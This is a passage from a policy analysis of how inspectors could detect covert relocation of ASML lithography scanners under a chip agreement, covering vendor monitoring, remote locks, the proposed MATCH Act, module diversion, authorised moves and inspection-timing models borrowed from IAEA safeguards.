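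The alarm is still useful because an inspectorate can use it to decide where to look. If several machines in one fab stop reporting together, the likely cause is a network fault. If only one stops, someone can telephone the fab, check a camera or walk to the bay. The inspectorate can take a few days to check on an EUV scanner, since relocating one takes about three months even by an optimistic estimate. It has less time for an immersion scanner.

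An agreement could make unexplained disconnections rarer by requiring operators to announce planned ones and to let an inspector see any machine that stays offline for more than, say, 72 hours. An operator with a faulty network cable would have little reason to refuse the inspection, but one that had moved the machine would need an excuse.

A working connection does not prove that a scanner is still in place, either. The data reaches ASML through the customer's own network, so a machine in another building of the same company could appear to report from the old address. A state might also leave a computer in the empty bay to send imitation data. ASML's engineers know how each machine drifts and wears, so a long imitation would be difficult. It would be harder still if the scanner signed its data with a secret key locked inside a part it can't run without.

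Vendor monitoring also shares a weakness with the inspectors' cameras. A government that expels inspectors can cut ASML's connections to its scanners the same day and order the company's local staff to stay home. ASML would know immediately that it had lost contact with every scanner in the country, but it could not tell which of them, if any, was being packed for removal.

### Disabling a scanner remotely

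In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. The machines need regular updates and servicing, and ASML could force a shutdown through the same channel. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when they discussed the risk.

This power would protect against someone seizing a fab and running its scanners in place. It offers less protection against relocation, because a shutdown command can only reach a connected machine, and a state has to disconnect a scanner to move it. The command would help only if it arrived before the scanner was disconnected, or if the scanner had to contact ASML before running again.

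A scanner that needed regular permission to run would be safer in this respect. For example, it might stop exposing wafers unless it received a signed code from ASML every 30 days. A hidden scanner could then run for at most 30 days after its last code, however skilled its crew, unless they defeated the lock. But a failure in ASML's systems could stop fabs around the world, at great cost to their owners. Governments that depend on those fabs might also object to a Dutch company, or anyone who could pressure it, having that power.

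### Locks that respond to movement

Makers of some advanced machine tools have used a more automatic safeguard for years. These tools cut metal parts so precisely that they can make components for missiles and uranium-enrichment centrifuges, so governments control their export. The maker fits a sensor that locks the controls if someone moves the machine. The controls stay locked until the maker checks the new location and issues a release code.

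These devices deter casual resale and force an honest buyer to report a move, but investigators have repeatedly found controlled machine tools in places their makers had not approved, including Russian arms factories since 2022. Public accounts seldom establish whether a machine had a working sensor, so they don't give a failure rate. An owner could disable the sensor, replace the locked controls, or get a release by lying about the destination.

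A similar lock might work better on a scanner than on a milling machine. Many companies sell controls for milling machines, so a workshop can replace the originals. No one sells replacement controls for an EUV scanner, and writing software to coordinate its stages, optics and light source would be a major project. A sensor would also easily detect a move that involves taking the scanner apart.

The lock's designers would have to stop a crew from removing the sensor and leaving it in the old bay. They could put sensors in several modules and make each module check for the others at start-up. They would also have to decide who may release the lock. If ASML alone can do it, a government could pressure ASML or bribe one of its engineers. Requiring a second code from the inspectorate would make that harder and give inspectors a record of every authorised move.

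A lock that took a state months to break would still be useful, but the state might do that work in advance on another scanner of the same model. An inspectorate would be unwise to add those months to its safety margin without testing the lock against skilled attackers.

### If the maker withdraws

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, an American bill introduced by members of both parties in April 2026, could show what happens when a vendor stops servicing its machines. The Netherlands and Japan currently let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including types those companies can no longer sell there, while American toolmakers may not service advanced Chinese fabs. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives an estimate of more than 300 DUV machines running in China.

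The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied countries 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to adopt controls like America's. If they did not, the United States would require licences for servicing machines at covered facilities in China and would adopt a policy of denying those licences. Covered facilities include Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips and all sites of certain companies, such as Huawei. For immersion scanners, the ban would cover all of China except existing fabs that foreign companies own and run.

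The Senate text defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates and troubleshooting, whether in person or remote. Under that text, ASML could not legally help a covered Chinese fab rebuild a scanner after a move, which fits the fourth premise's assumption that the vendor does not cooperate.

The ban would also cut off much of ASML's information about these machines. An engineer who replaces a laser sees where the scanner is, a remote diagnosis shows that it is running, and orders for parts include a delivery address. The bill doesn't expressly forbid ASML from receiving data from a machine, but it does forbid diagnosis, and a customer who gets no help in return has little reason to keep the connection open.

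ASML would have only a list of where each scanner stood when service ended. If Chinese companies moved 2 per cent of 300 machines each year for ordinary business reasons, about 18 entries would be wrong after three years, and ASML wouldn't know which. If a new agreement then required China to declare its scanners, inspectors could compare the declaration with ASML's list, but they could not treat each difference as a sign of cheating. ASML would still have current information about machines in the exempt foreign-owned fabs.

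ChinaTalk expects that, under the ban, the Chinese engineers who now service ASML's machines would do the same work for the fabs at higher pay. According to IO+, critics of the bill warn that Chinese chipmakers could dismantle, modify and copy the scanners they have. People who learned to do that could also move a scanner. The ban could therefore create the independent crews that the fourth premise assumes do not exist.

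The House of Representatives' version is milder. In April Freifeld reported for Reuters that the revised House bill would still require licences for servicing, but would no longer impose a policy of denying them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) also allows 240 days for diplomacy and expires after five years. Its wording on servicing is confusing, because it says officials would review service licences "under the same standard" just after a clause that sets a presumption of denial for exports. The difference between the House and Senate versions could be large for servicing, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. If officials granted licences, ASML's engineers could keep visiting, and a licence could require them to report each scanner's location.

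ASML might not be free to follow either version. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. An inspectorate that relied on ASML's reports would face the same problem, because a government planning to cheat could outlaw such reporting. An agreement would have to require its members to let vendors report and to protect the local staff who did so.

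The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 22 April (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), but neither chamber had held a floor vote by 22 July (TrendForce, *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, 2026). In November the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The bill's supporters have since tied it to the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego considers the MATCH Act too broad and says it may have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

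The more optimistic supporters of a service ban expect it to stop China's immersion scanners within a year, in which case the scanners' locations would matter much less. But if Chinese engineers kept the scanners running, they could move several hundred capable machines without ASML, and ASML could no longer say where the machines were.

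## Parts, retired machines and authorised moves

The four premises describe a complete, working scanner that leaves a declared fab in secret. They fit less well when a state takes only some of a scanner's modules, moves a retired machine, or has permission for the move. A state that quits the agreement can move its scanners openly.

### A scanner with modules missing

Fabs replace scanner parts all the time, so a crate leaving with one module looks like routine maintenance. The frame stays in its bay with the right serial plate, so an inspector who counts frames will get the correct number. Removing one module also takes fewer people and trucks than removing the whole scanner, and the operator can blame the stoppage on a fault.

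Whether the scanner is still present depends on which module is missing. It can't print without its light source or a stage, but replacing the missing part would make it work again. The projection optics, which shrink the mask's image onto the wafer, are much harder to replace. For EUV scanners, they come from the German firm Zeiss. Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* cites Zeiss's website for the claim that the mirrors take months to produce. If the optics are in another building, most of the scanner's value is there too.

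An agreement on chips should settle this point in advance. The negotiators of New START had a similar problem with missiles that come apart into stages, and agreed to count the first stage as the missile. A chip agreement could likewise count the projection optics as the scanner. A scanner would then count as having left the fab if its optics had left, wherever its frame was, and the owner of a set of optics in a warehouse would have to declare it like a whole machine.

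Inspectors would still want to check that the rest of the scanner was there, and the best way is to watch it work. An inspector could pick a scanner, supply a marked wafer and watch the operator expose it. If the wafer comes back with lines 13 nanometres wide in the right places, the machine must have a working source, optics and stages. The test should be a small burden on the fab, since fabs regularly expose test wafers. If each test took an hour, one inspector could test all 20 scanners in a large fab in about three working days.

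| What has gone | What an inspector would see | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Light source or stage | A scanner under repair | Look inside the open machine, then return for a test exposure after the repair |
| Projection optics | A scanner under long repair | Find the optics and read their serial number |
| A module that the vendor has since replaced | A scanner working normally | Account for the old module |
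| A spare module from the storeroom | No change in any scanner | Keep an inventory of major spares |

A test exposure can't detect the theft of a part that the vendor has unknowingly replaced. An operator might report a failed light source, install the replacement and keep the old one, which might need only a small repair. After doing this with other modules for several years, the operator could have much of a second scanner. The vendor could prevent this by requiring the operator to return each old module or destroy it in front of an inspector.

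### The parts in China's EUV prototype

The EUV prototype in Shenzhen is the best public evidence that parts can matter without a whole machine. Potkin reports that its builders salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. They also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Old equipment is not hard to find, because international banks regularly auction it, and auctions in China sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025.

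About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus.

None of this establishes that an EUV scanner went missing. The "older ASML machines" could be DUV scanners, which ASML sold to China legally. In an interview that AIChief republished, ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, said that reverse-engineering a machine requires having one, and that no EUV machine is in China. But Potkin's sources describe people studying EUV components. If both accounts are right, the components reached China separately from any whole machine, perhaps from suppliers or as spares. ASML's list of whole machines would not include them.

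Export records might not show these parts either. In December 2025 the Dutch programme Nieuwsuur reported that ASML had sold parts to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, an important supplier to the Chinese army, according to Reuters' *Leading Chip Equipment Maker ASML Sales Linked to Chinese Military* (2025). ASML could not confirm the report but said that it obeyed all export laws. Tom's Hardware reported that Judith Huismans, a China specialist at RAND Europe, said the Dutch government has no control over exports of such parts.

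An EUV scanner has about 100,000 components, so a register of every component in 340 machines would have 34 million entries, too many for an inspectorate to follow. Registering only each machine's light source, projection optics and two stages would reduce that to 1,360 entries. The Shenzhen team's experience suggests that this short list would cover much of what matters, because the team's main difficulty has been getting optics as good as Zeiss's. It could make up for other shortages by building a much bigger machine.

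### Hardware without the know-how

Gilli and colleagues give a reason to worry less about lost parts. They argue that access to an EUV machine could speed up work on particular components and reveal some design choices, but would not transfer the knowledge needed to reproduce the machine or keep it running well. Each subsystem has to work while the others produce heat, vibration and contamination. ASML and about 5,000 suppliers learned how to manage this over decades of failures and repairs, and much of what they know isn't written down.

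Running the machine takes experience too. ASML has about 10,000 customer-support engineers in its customers' fabs, and each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine unsupervised. Gilli and colleagues describe one who felt a slight distortion in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the machine would have stopped.

The argument is persuasive for a state that has never had an EUV scanner and obtains a few modules, but much weaker for one that already runs EUV scanners in declared fabs. If such a state has hidden one of its scanners, a light source from another of the same model can serve as a spare part, because ASML has already solved the integration problem. The state's engineers may also have worked beside ASML's for years, and a year of training is short compared with the time needed to build a site.

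Gilli and colleagues also judge success by whether a machine is competitive, but an inspectorate has to worry about much smaller quantities. In October 2026 the Shanghai company Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source, with a claimed 90 per cent of its components made in China. It produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Commercial scanners use several hundred watts. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade.

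If a 300-watt source supports 150 wafers an hour and speed falls in proportion to power, a 15-watt source would support 7.5 wafers an hour. At 20 exposures a wafer, it would produce 2,625 finished wafers in 7,000 hours, with room for about 157,000 large processors. No company would buy such a machine, but its output would be very large under an agreement that counts chips by the dozen. This calculation assumes a source that runs reliably all year and optics good enough to use its light, and China has not demonstrated either. A set of optics missing from a declared scanner would therefore be a serious matter even if the scanner's frame never moved.

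The argument that China lacks the necessary know-how is getting weaker for DUV machines. Gilli and colleagues point out that China has not caught up even with the immersion scanners of the late 2000s, and that the five Chinese machines due for delivery in 2026 are still in development. In *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, Potkin reports that a source told Reuters mass production had begun, with about 20 machines planned for 2027. The same source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's, so the two accounts disagree mainly about whether to describe the five machines as in development or in mass production.

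*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese-made DUV and EUV machines will be in large-scale commercial use. Its initial estimate is the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV. This progress would affect an inspectorate earlier, because a domestic toolmaker that can assemble even a mediocre immersion scanner employs people who could rebuild an ASML one or repair it with salvaged parts. The toolmaker's own machines would also be missing from ASML's list, so inspectors would have to register them at the factory.

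Mistakes may reveal that some engineers have taken a scanner apart to study it. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) repeats a claim, made by unnamed sources in The National Interest, that Chinese engineers broke an ASML machine while studying it and then had to ask ASML for technical support. The story is thinly sourced, but a service engineer can often tell a worn part from one that someone has removed and put back badly. An agreement could require the vendor to report badly refitted parts.

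### Retired and stored machines

A retired scanner is easier to move unnoticed than a working one. The fab doesn't have to plan production around its absence, and it may have no live connection for ASML to monitor. If it is already in crates, no time is needed to dismantle it. On the low estimates given earlier, a complete EUV scanner could go from crates to producing usable wafers in about ten weeks, compared with 13 for a working machine. A retired machine might well take longer, since its owner had some reason to stop using it.

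ASML's list includes 26 decommissioned EUV machines. Fouquet told TechCrunch that machines customers no longer used had been dismantled and returned to ASML. If so, inspectors would find them in a small number of buildings. But ASML might have scrapped some, kept others in crates and used the rest for spares, so the 26 entries could correspond to many fewer sets of optics. Inspectors should ask to see each set, seal those in storage and watch ASML destroy any it no longer wants. A machine should stay on the register until inspectors have accounted for its optics in this way.

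A stored machine may also belong to a company in another country. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC bought an EUV scanner that is still in the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026). A register that covered only working fabs would omit a machine like this.

The trade in second-hand DUV scanners is larger and more routine. Since 1997, ASML has bought back machines from its PAS 5500 line, which it launched in 1991. These are too old to matter much for AI chips, but ASML now also refurbishes early machines from its TWINSCAN NXT line, which includes immersion scanners. ASML says that almost every lithography system it has sold is still in use at a customer's fab, so few are sitting in storage, but many could eventually be resold.

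Refurbishment can make a register inaccurate. ASML refurbishes PAS machines at factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands by taking each one apart into modules, which it cleans, repairs and reassembles. If a refurbisher fits the lens from one scanner to the frame of another and doesn't report it, the mismatch will look like an illicit swap to the next inspector. Refurbishers should therefore record where both the optics and the frame go.

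Resale creates a different risk, because a scanner may sit with a dealer between two owners. An agreement could require the seller and the buyer to file separate reports of each sale. If the seller reported sending a scanner and no buyer reported receiving it within 14 days, inspectors would ask the dealer to show them the scanner. They would need to act quickly if it were an immersion scanner, because a practised crew might get it working within three weeks of its removal from the old fab.

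### Moves with permission

Companies have good reasons to move scanners between declared fabs, as Intel did from Oregon to Leixlip. An agreement that banned such moves would be expensive and hard to negotiate. But a lawful move would give a cheating state much of what it lacks, including a trained crew, the maker's fixtures and an excuse for wide loads at the gate. By the time the crates leave, the state has dismantled the scanner without breaking any rule. If it diverts them on the road, it has already completed three of the 13 weeks in the low estimate for relocating an EUV scanner, or one of the four for an immersion scanner.

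The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement addresses a similar problem for nuclear material. A state that plans to export a significant quantity normally has to notify the agency at least two weeks before packing it, so that inspectors can identify the material and seal the containers before they leave.

Suppose an operator announces on 1 May that it will start dismantling an EUV scanner on 1 June and send it to another declared fab 300 kilometres away. Before the crew begins, inspectors watch a test exposure, record the serial numbers of the major modules, and count the scanners that are supposed to stay. As the crew packs each large module, the inspectors seal its crate and attach a tracker. The operator has declared the route and expects the last truck to arrive on 28 June. A second team at the new fab checks the seals and reads the serial numbers as the crates arrive.

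Each step blocks a different deception. The test exposure and serial numbers prevent the operator from sending a worn-out machine in place of the good one. Counting the remaining scanners before and after the move prevents a second one from leaving under the same permit. Because the route is declared, the operator has to explain an unplanned stop of several hours. The check on arrival catches an operator who has sent 39 containers instead of 40.

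Scanners often arrive in several shipments, as Intel's did at Leixlip, which makes the arrival date harder to define. Hess (2026) reports in *Albany NanoTech Complex acquires ASML High NA EUV tools for chip research* that parts of a High-NA machine had reached a research centre in New York State by July 2026. An operator could use a long delivery schedule to keep a vital module out of sight for months. To prevent this, the agreement could let the bulky supporting equipment travel first and require the optics to go last, directly from the old bay to the new fab. If inspectors count the optics as the scanner, the machine is then in transit for only a day or two.

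A missed arrival will usually have an ordinary explanation, such as a broken truck or a closed road. The inspectorate should therefore start by asking the operator what happened rather than accusing it, but it should ask the same day. The operator could have 24 hours to say where every crate is and another 48 to let an inspector see them. If the operator can't do both, the inspectorate should treat the scanner as missing since the last seal check and tell the other parties. Three weeks of correspondence would use up less than a third of the remaining time for an EUV scanner and all of it for an immersion machine.

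Inspectors can't repeat the test exposure until engineers have rebuilt the scanner, which can take months. The operator should therefore also declare when it expects the first exposure. If that exposure is late, inspectors can visit the partly rebuilt machine and check that the optics are still in it.

The workload looks manageable for EUV scanners. If companies moved 2 per cent of the 314 working machines each year, they would make about six moves. With 48 new machines a year, as in 2025, inspectors would attend roughly one arrival a week. New immersion scanners would add two or three arrivals a week, not counting resales.

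### Leaving the agreement openly

A state could also expel the inspectors, announce that the agreement no longer binds it and move its scanners openly. North Korea did something similar with nuclear equipment. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals, disabled the agency's cameras at Yongbyon and ordered the inspectors out. The following month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea said one day was enough, because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993 before suspending an earlier withdrawal.

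Nobody needs help detecting a move like that. The time other governments have before the state gets chips matters more, and the difficulty of relocating scanners adds to that time only if the state relocates them. It can instead leave every scanner in place and start making forbidden chips in its declared fabs.

If processing a wafer takes two months, the first chips would appear about two months after the state changed its production, or sooner if it already had suitable wafers partly finished. Moving the scanner first would lengthen the wait to about five months for an EUV scanner, even on the low estimate, and about three for an immersion scanner. A state would accept that delay only if it feared losing the scanners if it left them in place, for instance because other governments might bomb the fab.

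The vendor matters more after an open departure than during a covert relocation. ASML can withdraw its staff, parts and software at once, and the makers of EUV resist can stop deliveries. Gilli and colleagues' point about maintenance then applies fully, but the resulting decline would take months and would not prevent production of the first chips.

A state planning to leave the agreement would therefore want to stock up beforehand, and inspectors in its declared fabs might notice. Resist spoils, so a large delivery would be unusual. Several spare light sources for one scanner, or masks for an AI processor in a fab that had declared only phone chips, would be worth reporting while the state was still a member. The agreement should also keep inspections going throughout any notice period, so that inspectors could see whether the state was preparing to move its scanners or change what its fabs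 produce.

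## How long an inspection gap can be

On the low estimates, a determined government needs about three months to move an EUV scanner and get usable wafers from it, and about one month to do the same with an immersion scanner. Figures like these can help an inspectorate decide how often to visit and how much to worry about a missed visit. Nuclear inspectors have reasoned this way for decades.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

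The IAEA plans its inspections around conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume the state has already built every plant it needs, tested the process on dummy material and made the rest of the bomb. They also leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
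|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | One year |

The IAEA's goals concern the sudden diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough material for one bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection time should approximately match conversion time, though a longer detection time may be acceptable in a state where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

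For the most dangerous material, even nuclear safeguards allow inspection gaps longer than the conversion time, presumably because weekly inspections would cost too much. A state that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the bomb parts nearly three weeks before the next one.

It fits better for used fuel. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010) describes German storage sites where inspectors took a full inventory once a year and checked a sample of seals every three months. The IAEA also accepts some chance of failing to detect a violation when it samples. Baker puts the agency's target at a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection for the most sensitive material.

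### Relocation time as the equivalent

For scanners, the nearest equivalent to conversion time is the minimum relocation time, L:

L = removal + transport + installation + requalification.

If two stages overlap, for instance because engineers start rebuilding before the last truck arrives, the overlap counts only once.

Both measures estimate how long a violator has to wait for any benefit. Neither includes construction, because a state can build a scanner hall before it moves anything, just as it can build a plant to convert plutonium in advance.

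The two cases differ in what happens when the time runs out. A state that converts a significant quantity of plutonium has the core of a bomb, and finding out a week later changes little. A relocated scanner has produced almost nothing on the first day after L, and its output then accumulates daily, so late detection may still prevent most of the production.

The evidence for L is also much weaker. Several governments have made bombs and know how long the metalwork takes, but none is known to have relocated an EUV scanner in secret. The estimates of L come from a few commercial installations and some guesswork.

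The examples below use L = 180 days for an EUV scanner and L = 60 days for an immersion scanner. These illustrative values are slightly below the central estimates of 28 weeks and ten weeks. An inspectorate that followed the IAEA's practice would instead plan for the low estimates, about 91 days and 28 days.

### Visits at fixed intervals

Suppose inspectors visit every I days and a state starts dismantling a scanner just after they leave. The scanner becomes useful after L days and the inspectors return after I days. Covert production before the next visit therefore lasts at most

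max(0, I − L) days.

If L = 60 days, the state gets 30 days of production before inspectors see the empty bay with quarterly visits, and none with monthly visits.

The scanner in the opening example supports 52,500 finished wafers a year, or about 144 a day. The example's assumptions are close to commercial figures. Its throughput of 150 wafers an hour falls between Van Gerven's two figures for ASML's High-NA production model. Its 20 EUV exposures per wafer are within the range of 19 to 25 that trade reports give for the 3-nanometre processes of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

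| Days between visits | Covert production, L = 180 days | Covert production, L = 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | None |
| 90 | None | 30 days, about 4,300 wafers |
| 180 | None | 120 days, about 17,300 wafers |
| 365 | 185 days, about 26,600 wafers | 305 days, about 43,900 wafers |

These figures measure exposure capacity. If a wafer takes two months to process, most of the 4,300 wafers would still be unfinished when the inspectors came back after 30 days. The figures are also rough for immersion machines, which need a different number of exposures per wafer.

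Even if the scanner ran only 30 per cent of the time and only 10 per cent of its chips worked, it would support about 320 working processors a day, far above the draft agreement's 16-chip threshold. An inspectorate enforcing such a limit should keep I below L, because even a few days of production would exceed the limit.

In the formula, I is the time from one reliable check to the next. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days, with no cameras or seals in between, and a state then bars them for 60 days starting on the day their next visit is due. The state may have started dismantling the scanner just after the last visit, so by the time inspectors return it would have had 90 days. If cameras and seals had worked until the day inspectors were barred, the gap would have been only 60 days.

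Other governments also need time to act. Avenhaus and Krieger regard this as the weak point of deadlines based on conversion time, because a serious international response may take weeks or months after detection. If R is the time needed for a response, inspectors must visit often enough that

I + R ≤ L.

With R = 30 days and the low EUV estimate of 91 days, a visit every two months is just enough. With the low immersion estimate of 28 days, no schedule is enough, because even a camera that raised the alarm the moment a crew started work would leave governments two days short of R.

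### Visits at random

An inspectorate could also come without warning. Suppose visits occur at random with an average rate of λ a day, and that one visit gives no clue to the date of the next. To find the chance that no visit falls within L, divide L into n short slices of time. The chance of a visit in any one slice is about λL ÷ n, so the chance of none in any slice is (1 − λL ÷ n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

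exp(−λL).

For monthly visits and L = 180 days, λL is 6 and the chance is about 0.2 per cent. The table also includes the low estimates.

| L | Weekly visits on average | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Almost zero | 0.2% | 14% |
| 91 days (low EUV estimate) | Almost zero | 5% | 36% |
| 60 days | 0.02% | 14% | 51% |
| 28 days (low immersion estimate) | 2% | 39% | 73% |

For a 95 per cent chance of at least one visit within L, λL must be about 3, which means the average time between visits must be about a third of L. That is about 30 days for the low EUV estimate of L and about nine days for the low immersion estimate.

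A visit helps only if inspectors check the right machine. If each visit checks a given scanner with probability p, independently of other visits, then visits that check it occur at rate λp, and the chance that none does so during a period L is exp(−λpL). Inspectors can count the scanners in a hall within minutes, so p can be 1 for an empty bay. But if the state has put a decoy in the bay, they may need a test exposure to detect it. Suppose they visit once a month on average and test five of a fab's 20 scanners each time, so that p is 0.25. The chance that they never test the decoy within 60 days is then 61 per cent, compared with 14 per cent if they tested every scanner at each visit.

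The state may also have an excuse for the first few days, because an inspector might accept that a scanner with its covers off and two modules missing is under repair. If the excuse works for ten days, an inspection can expose a 28-day immersion move only during the remaining 18. The chance that no monthly visit falls in the period when the move can be detected then rises from 39 to 55 per cent.

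Advance notice of an inspection does little to help a state hide a missing EUV scanner. Baker notes that the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of inspections, and nobody can reinstall an EUV scanner in a day. Notice matters more for small machines. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection, and a state could do the same with a dry DUV scanner that fits on one truck.

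### Choosing between fixed and random visits

At the same average rate, unannounced visits allow more covert production on average than visits on a fixed schedule. If no visit has come by day L, the average wait for the next one is still 1 ÷ λ days, because the time already passed doesn't affect how much longer the wait will be. The expected length of covert production is therefore exp(−λL) ÷ λ days. For quarterly visits and L = 60 days, that is 46 days, against 30 with a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule always does at least as well on this measure, because exp(−λL) is never smaller than 1 − λL.

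The comparison changes if the aim is to catch the state before it produces anything. When I is longer than L, a fixed schedule always fails, because the state can start just after a visit. Random quarterly visits would succeed 49 per cent of the time when L is 60 days. When I is shorter than L, the fixed schedule always succeeds and random visits sometimes fail.

Mathematicians study choices like this as inspection games, in which an inspector decides when to look and an operator decides when to cheat. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) divides these games into two families. In "playing for time" games, the operator wants to delay detection as long as possible. In "critical time" games, the inspector wins by detecting the violation before a deadline and otherwise loses.

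In a simple playing-for-time game, the inspector makes one visit during the year and a full count at the end, and both always detect a violation. If the visit comes after four months, the operator cheats just after it and goes undetected for eight months. The best time for the visit is the middle of the year, which limits the operator to six months whether the cheating starts on 1 January or just after the visit. With k evenly spaced visits, the longest time to detection is 1 ÷ (k + 1) of a year.

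Keeping the inspection date secret reduces the expected detection time from six months to 12 ÷ e, or about 4.4 months, if the operator has to choose a starting date before the year begins. This advantage disappears if the operator can wait and see whether the inspector has come.

The book also covers a model by Avenhaus and Canty in which both sides can revise their plans during the year. In that model too, the inspectorate loses nothing by publishing its schedule, as long as it spaces the visits properly. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that unannounced inspections are attractive in theory but hard to organise and a burden on the operator.

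The adaptive models fit scanners better because a government doesn't have to set the date of a move in advance. It can hold a crew and a finished hall ready for months and start work on the evening the inspectors leave.

If a single visit misses a violation half the time, the best time to inspect moves from six months to four, and the expected detection time rises from six months to eight. For scanners, better tests might help more than extra visits. An inspector who can always tell a decoy from the real machine brings the expected detection time back to six months without another visit.

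The case for random timing is stronger in critical-time games. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) defines the critical time as the longest that inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its objectives. In an example from Avenhaus and Krieger, an inspector has three possible dates, can make only one visit, and must detect a violation at the first date after it starts. The best policy is to choose each date with a probability of one third. The inspector still fails two times out of three, but would always fail if the violator could predict the date.

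A fixed yearly quota of inspections creates another problem, because the operator can count the visits and work out when no more are due. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a model from the 1960s in which the inspector spreads a given number of visits over a larger number of periods while the operator keeps track of them. If the operator knows that inspectors may come four times a year, and they have already come four times by the end of September, it can expect three months without a visit. A rule of exactly one surprise visit a quarter has the same flaw. After a visit on 2 January, the next can't come before April, a gap at least three times as long as the low immersion estimate. The exponential formula holds only if the inspectorate can always return the following week.

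Relocation does not fit either family exactly. The state gains nothing for the first L days after moving the scanner, then gains more each day after that. An inspectorate that can visit more often than every L days should therefore do so on a fixed schedule, and add a few unannounced test exposures to make decoys riskier. Otherwise, it should keep its visit dates unpredictable.

Slow relocation can also help deter cheating. In Avenhaus and Krieger's deterrence model, an operator obeys the rules if the gain per unit of undetected time, multiplied by the expected detection time, is less than the penalty for being caught. For a scanner, the gain starts only after the relocation time, L. With quarterly visits, a 60-day relocation leaves 30 profitable days and a 28-day one leaves 62, so the penalty would have to be about twice as large to deter the faster move. Nobody has assigned realistic values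 to such gains and penalties, even for nuclear inspections.

The cheat's attitude to uncertainty also matters. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) models an employer who checks whether a worker on a long project is shirking. Periodic checks are best if the worker's effort mainly brings success sooner, and random checks if it mainly delays a disaster, because the two kinds of work give the worker different attitudes to the timing of punishment. A government willing to gamble on when inspectors will arrive may likewise respond differently from one that wants to know exactly how many days it has before the next visit.

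### Prepared sites, several machines and study

L already assumes a finished site. If the hall is unfinished, the state has to wait only for the construction that remains after dismantling and transport. Suppose the hall takes 365 days to build, construction began 300 days before dismantling began, and dismantling and transport take 35 days. The crates would arrive 30 days before the hall is ready. Starting construction 30 days earlier would have avoided the delay.

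Preparation could reduce L further. The state might practise on a retired scanner, or fill the secret hall with replaced modules it had kept. If the hall then lacked only the projection optics, the state would need to move and align only those. Nobody has published an estimate for that case, but L could be well below 91 days.

Four scanners moved at once by four crews have the same L as one scanner but produce four times as much. If there is only one experienced crew, the second machine starts later, so total output grows more slowly. If the hidden line needs both an EUV and an immersion scanner, it can't start until both are ready.

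Taking more machines also makes detection more likely when inspectors test only a sample. In the fab with 20 scanners, inspectors test five on each monthly visit. They miss a single decoy on 75 per cent of visits, but if there are four decoys, they miss all of them on only 28 per cent. Replacing four scanners instead of one lowers the chance of going 60 days undetected from 61 to 24 per cent. It also lowers expected covert output from about 73 machine-days to about 40, because inspectors usually end the larger scheme earlier. The number taken affects detection only if decoys fill the bays, because any visit would find an empty bay.

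A state that wants to study a scanner can start as soon as the crates reach a warehouse, because it doesn't have to make the machine work. On the low estimates, getting the crates there takes about three weeks for an EUV machine and one week for an immersion machine. With quarterly visits, the state would then have about 69 days to study the EUV machine, or 83 to study the immersion machine, before anyone noticed. Returning the machine afterwards would not undo the harm, because the engineers would keep their measurements and drawings.

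However, a state often doesn't need to relocate a scanner to study it. A state that owns scanners can take one apart in its declared fab and call the work maintenance, so moving it mainly provides privacy. Gilli and colleagues argue that possessing a machine does not transfer the knowledge needed to build one, which would also limit what the state could learn. But L provides almost no protection against study, so an agreement meant to prevent it would need cameras or frequent visits even for EUV machines.

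### Bounding harm without knowing location

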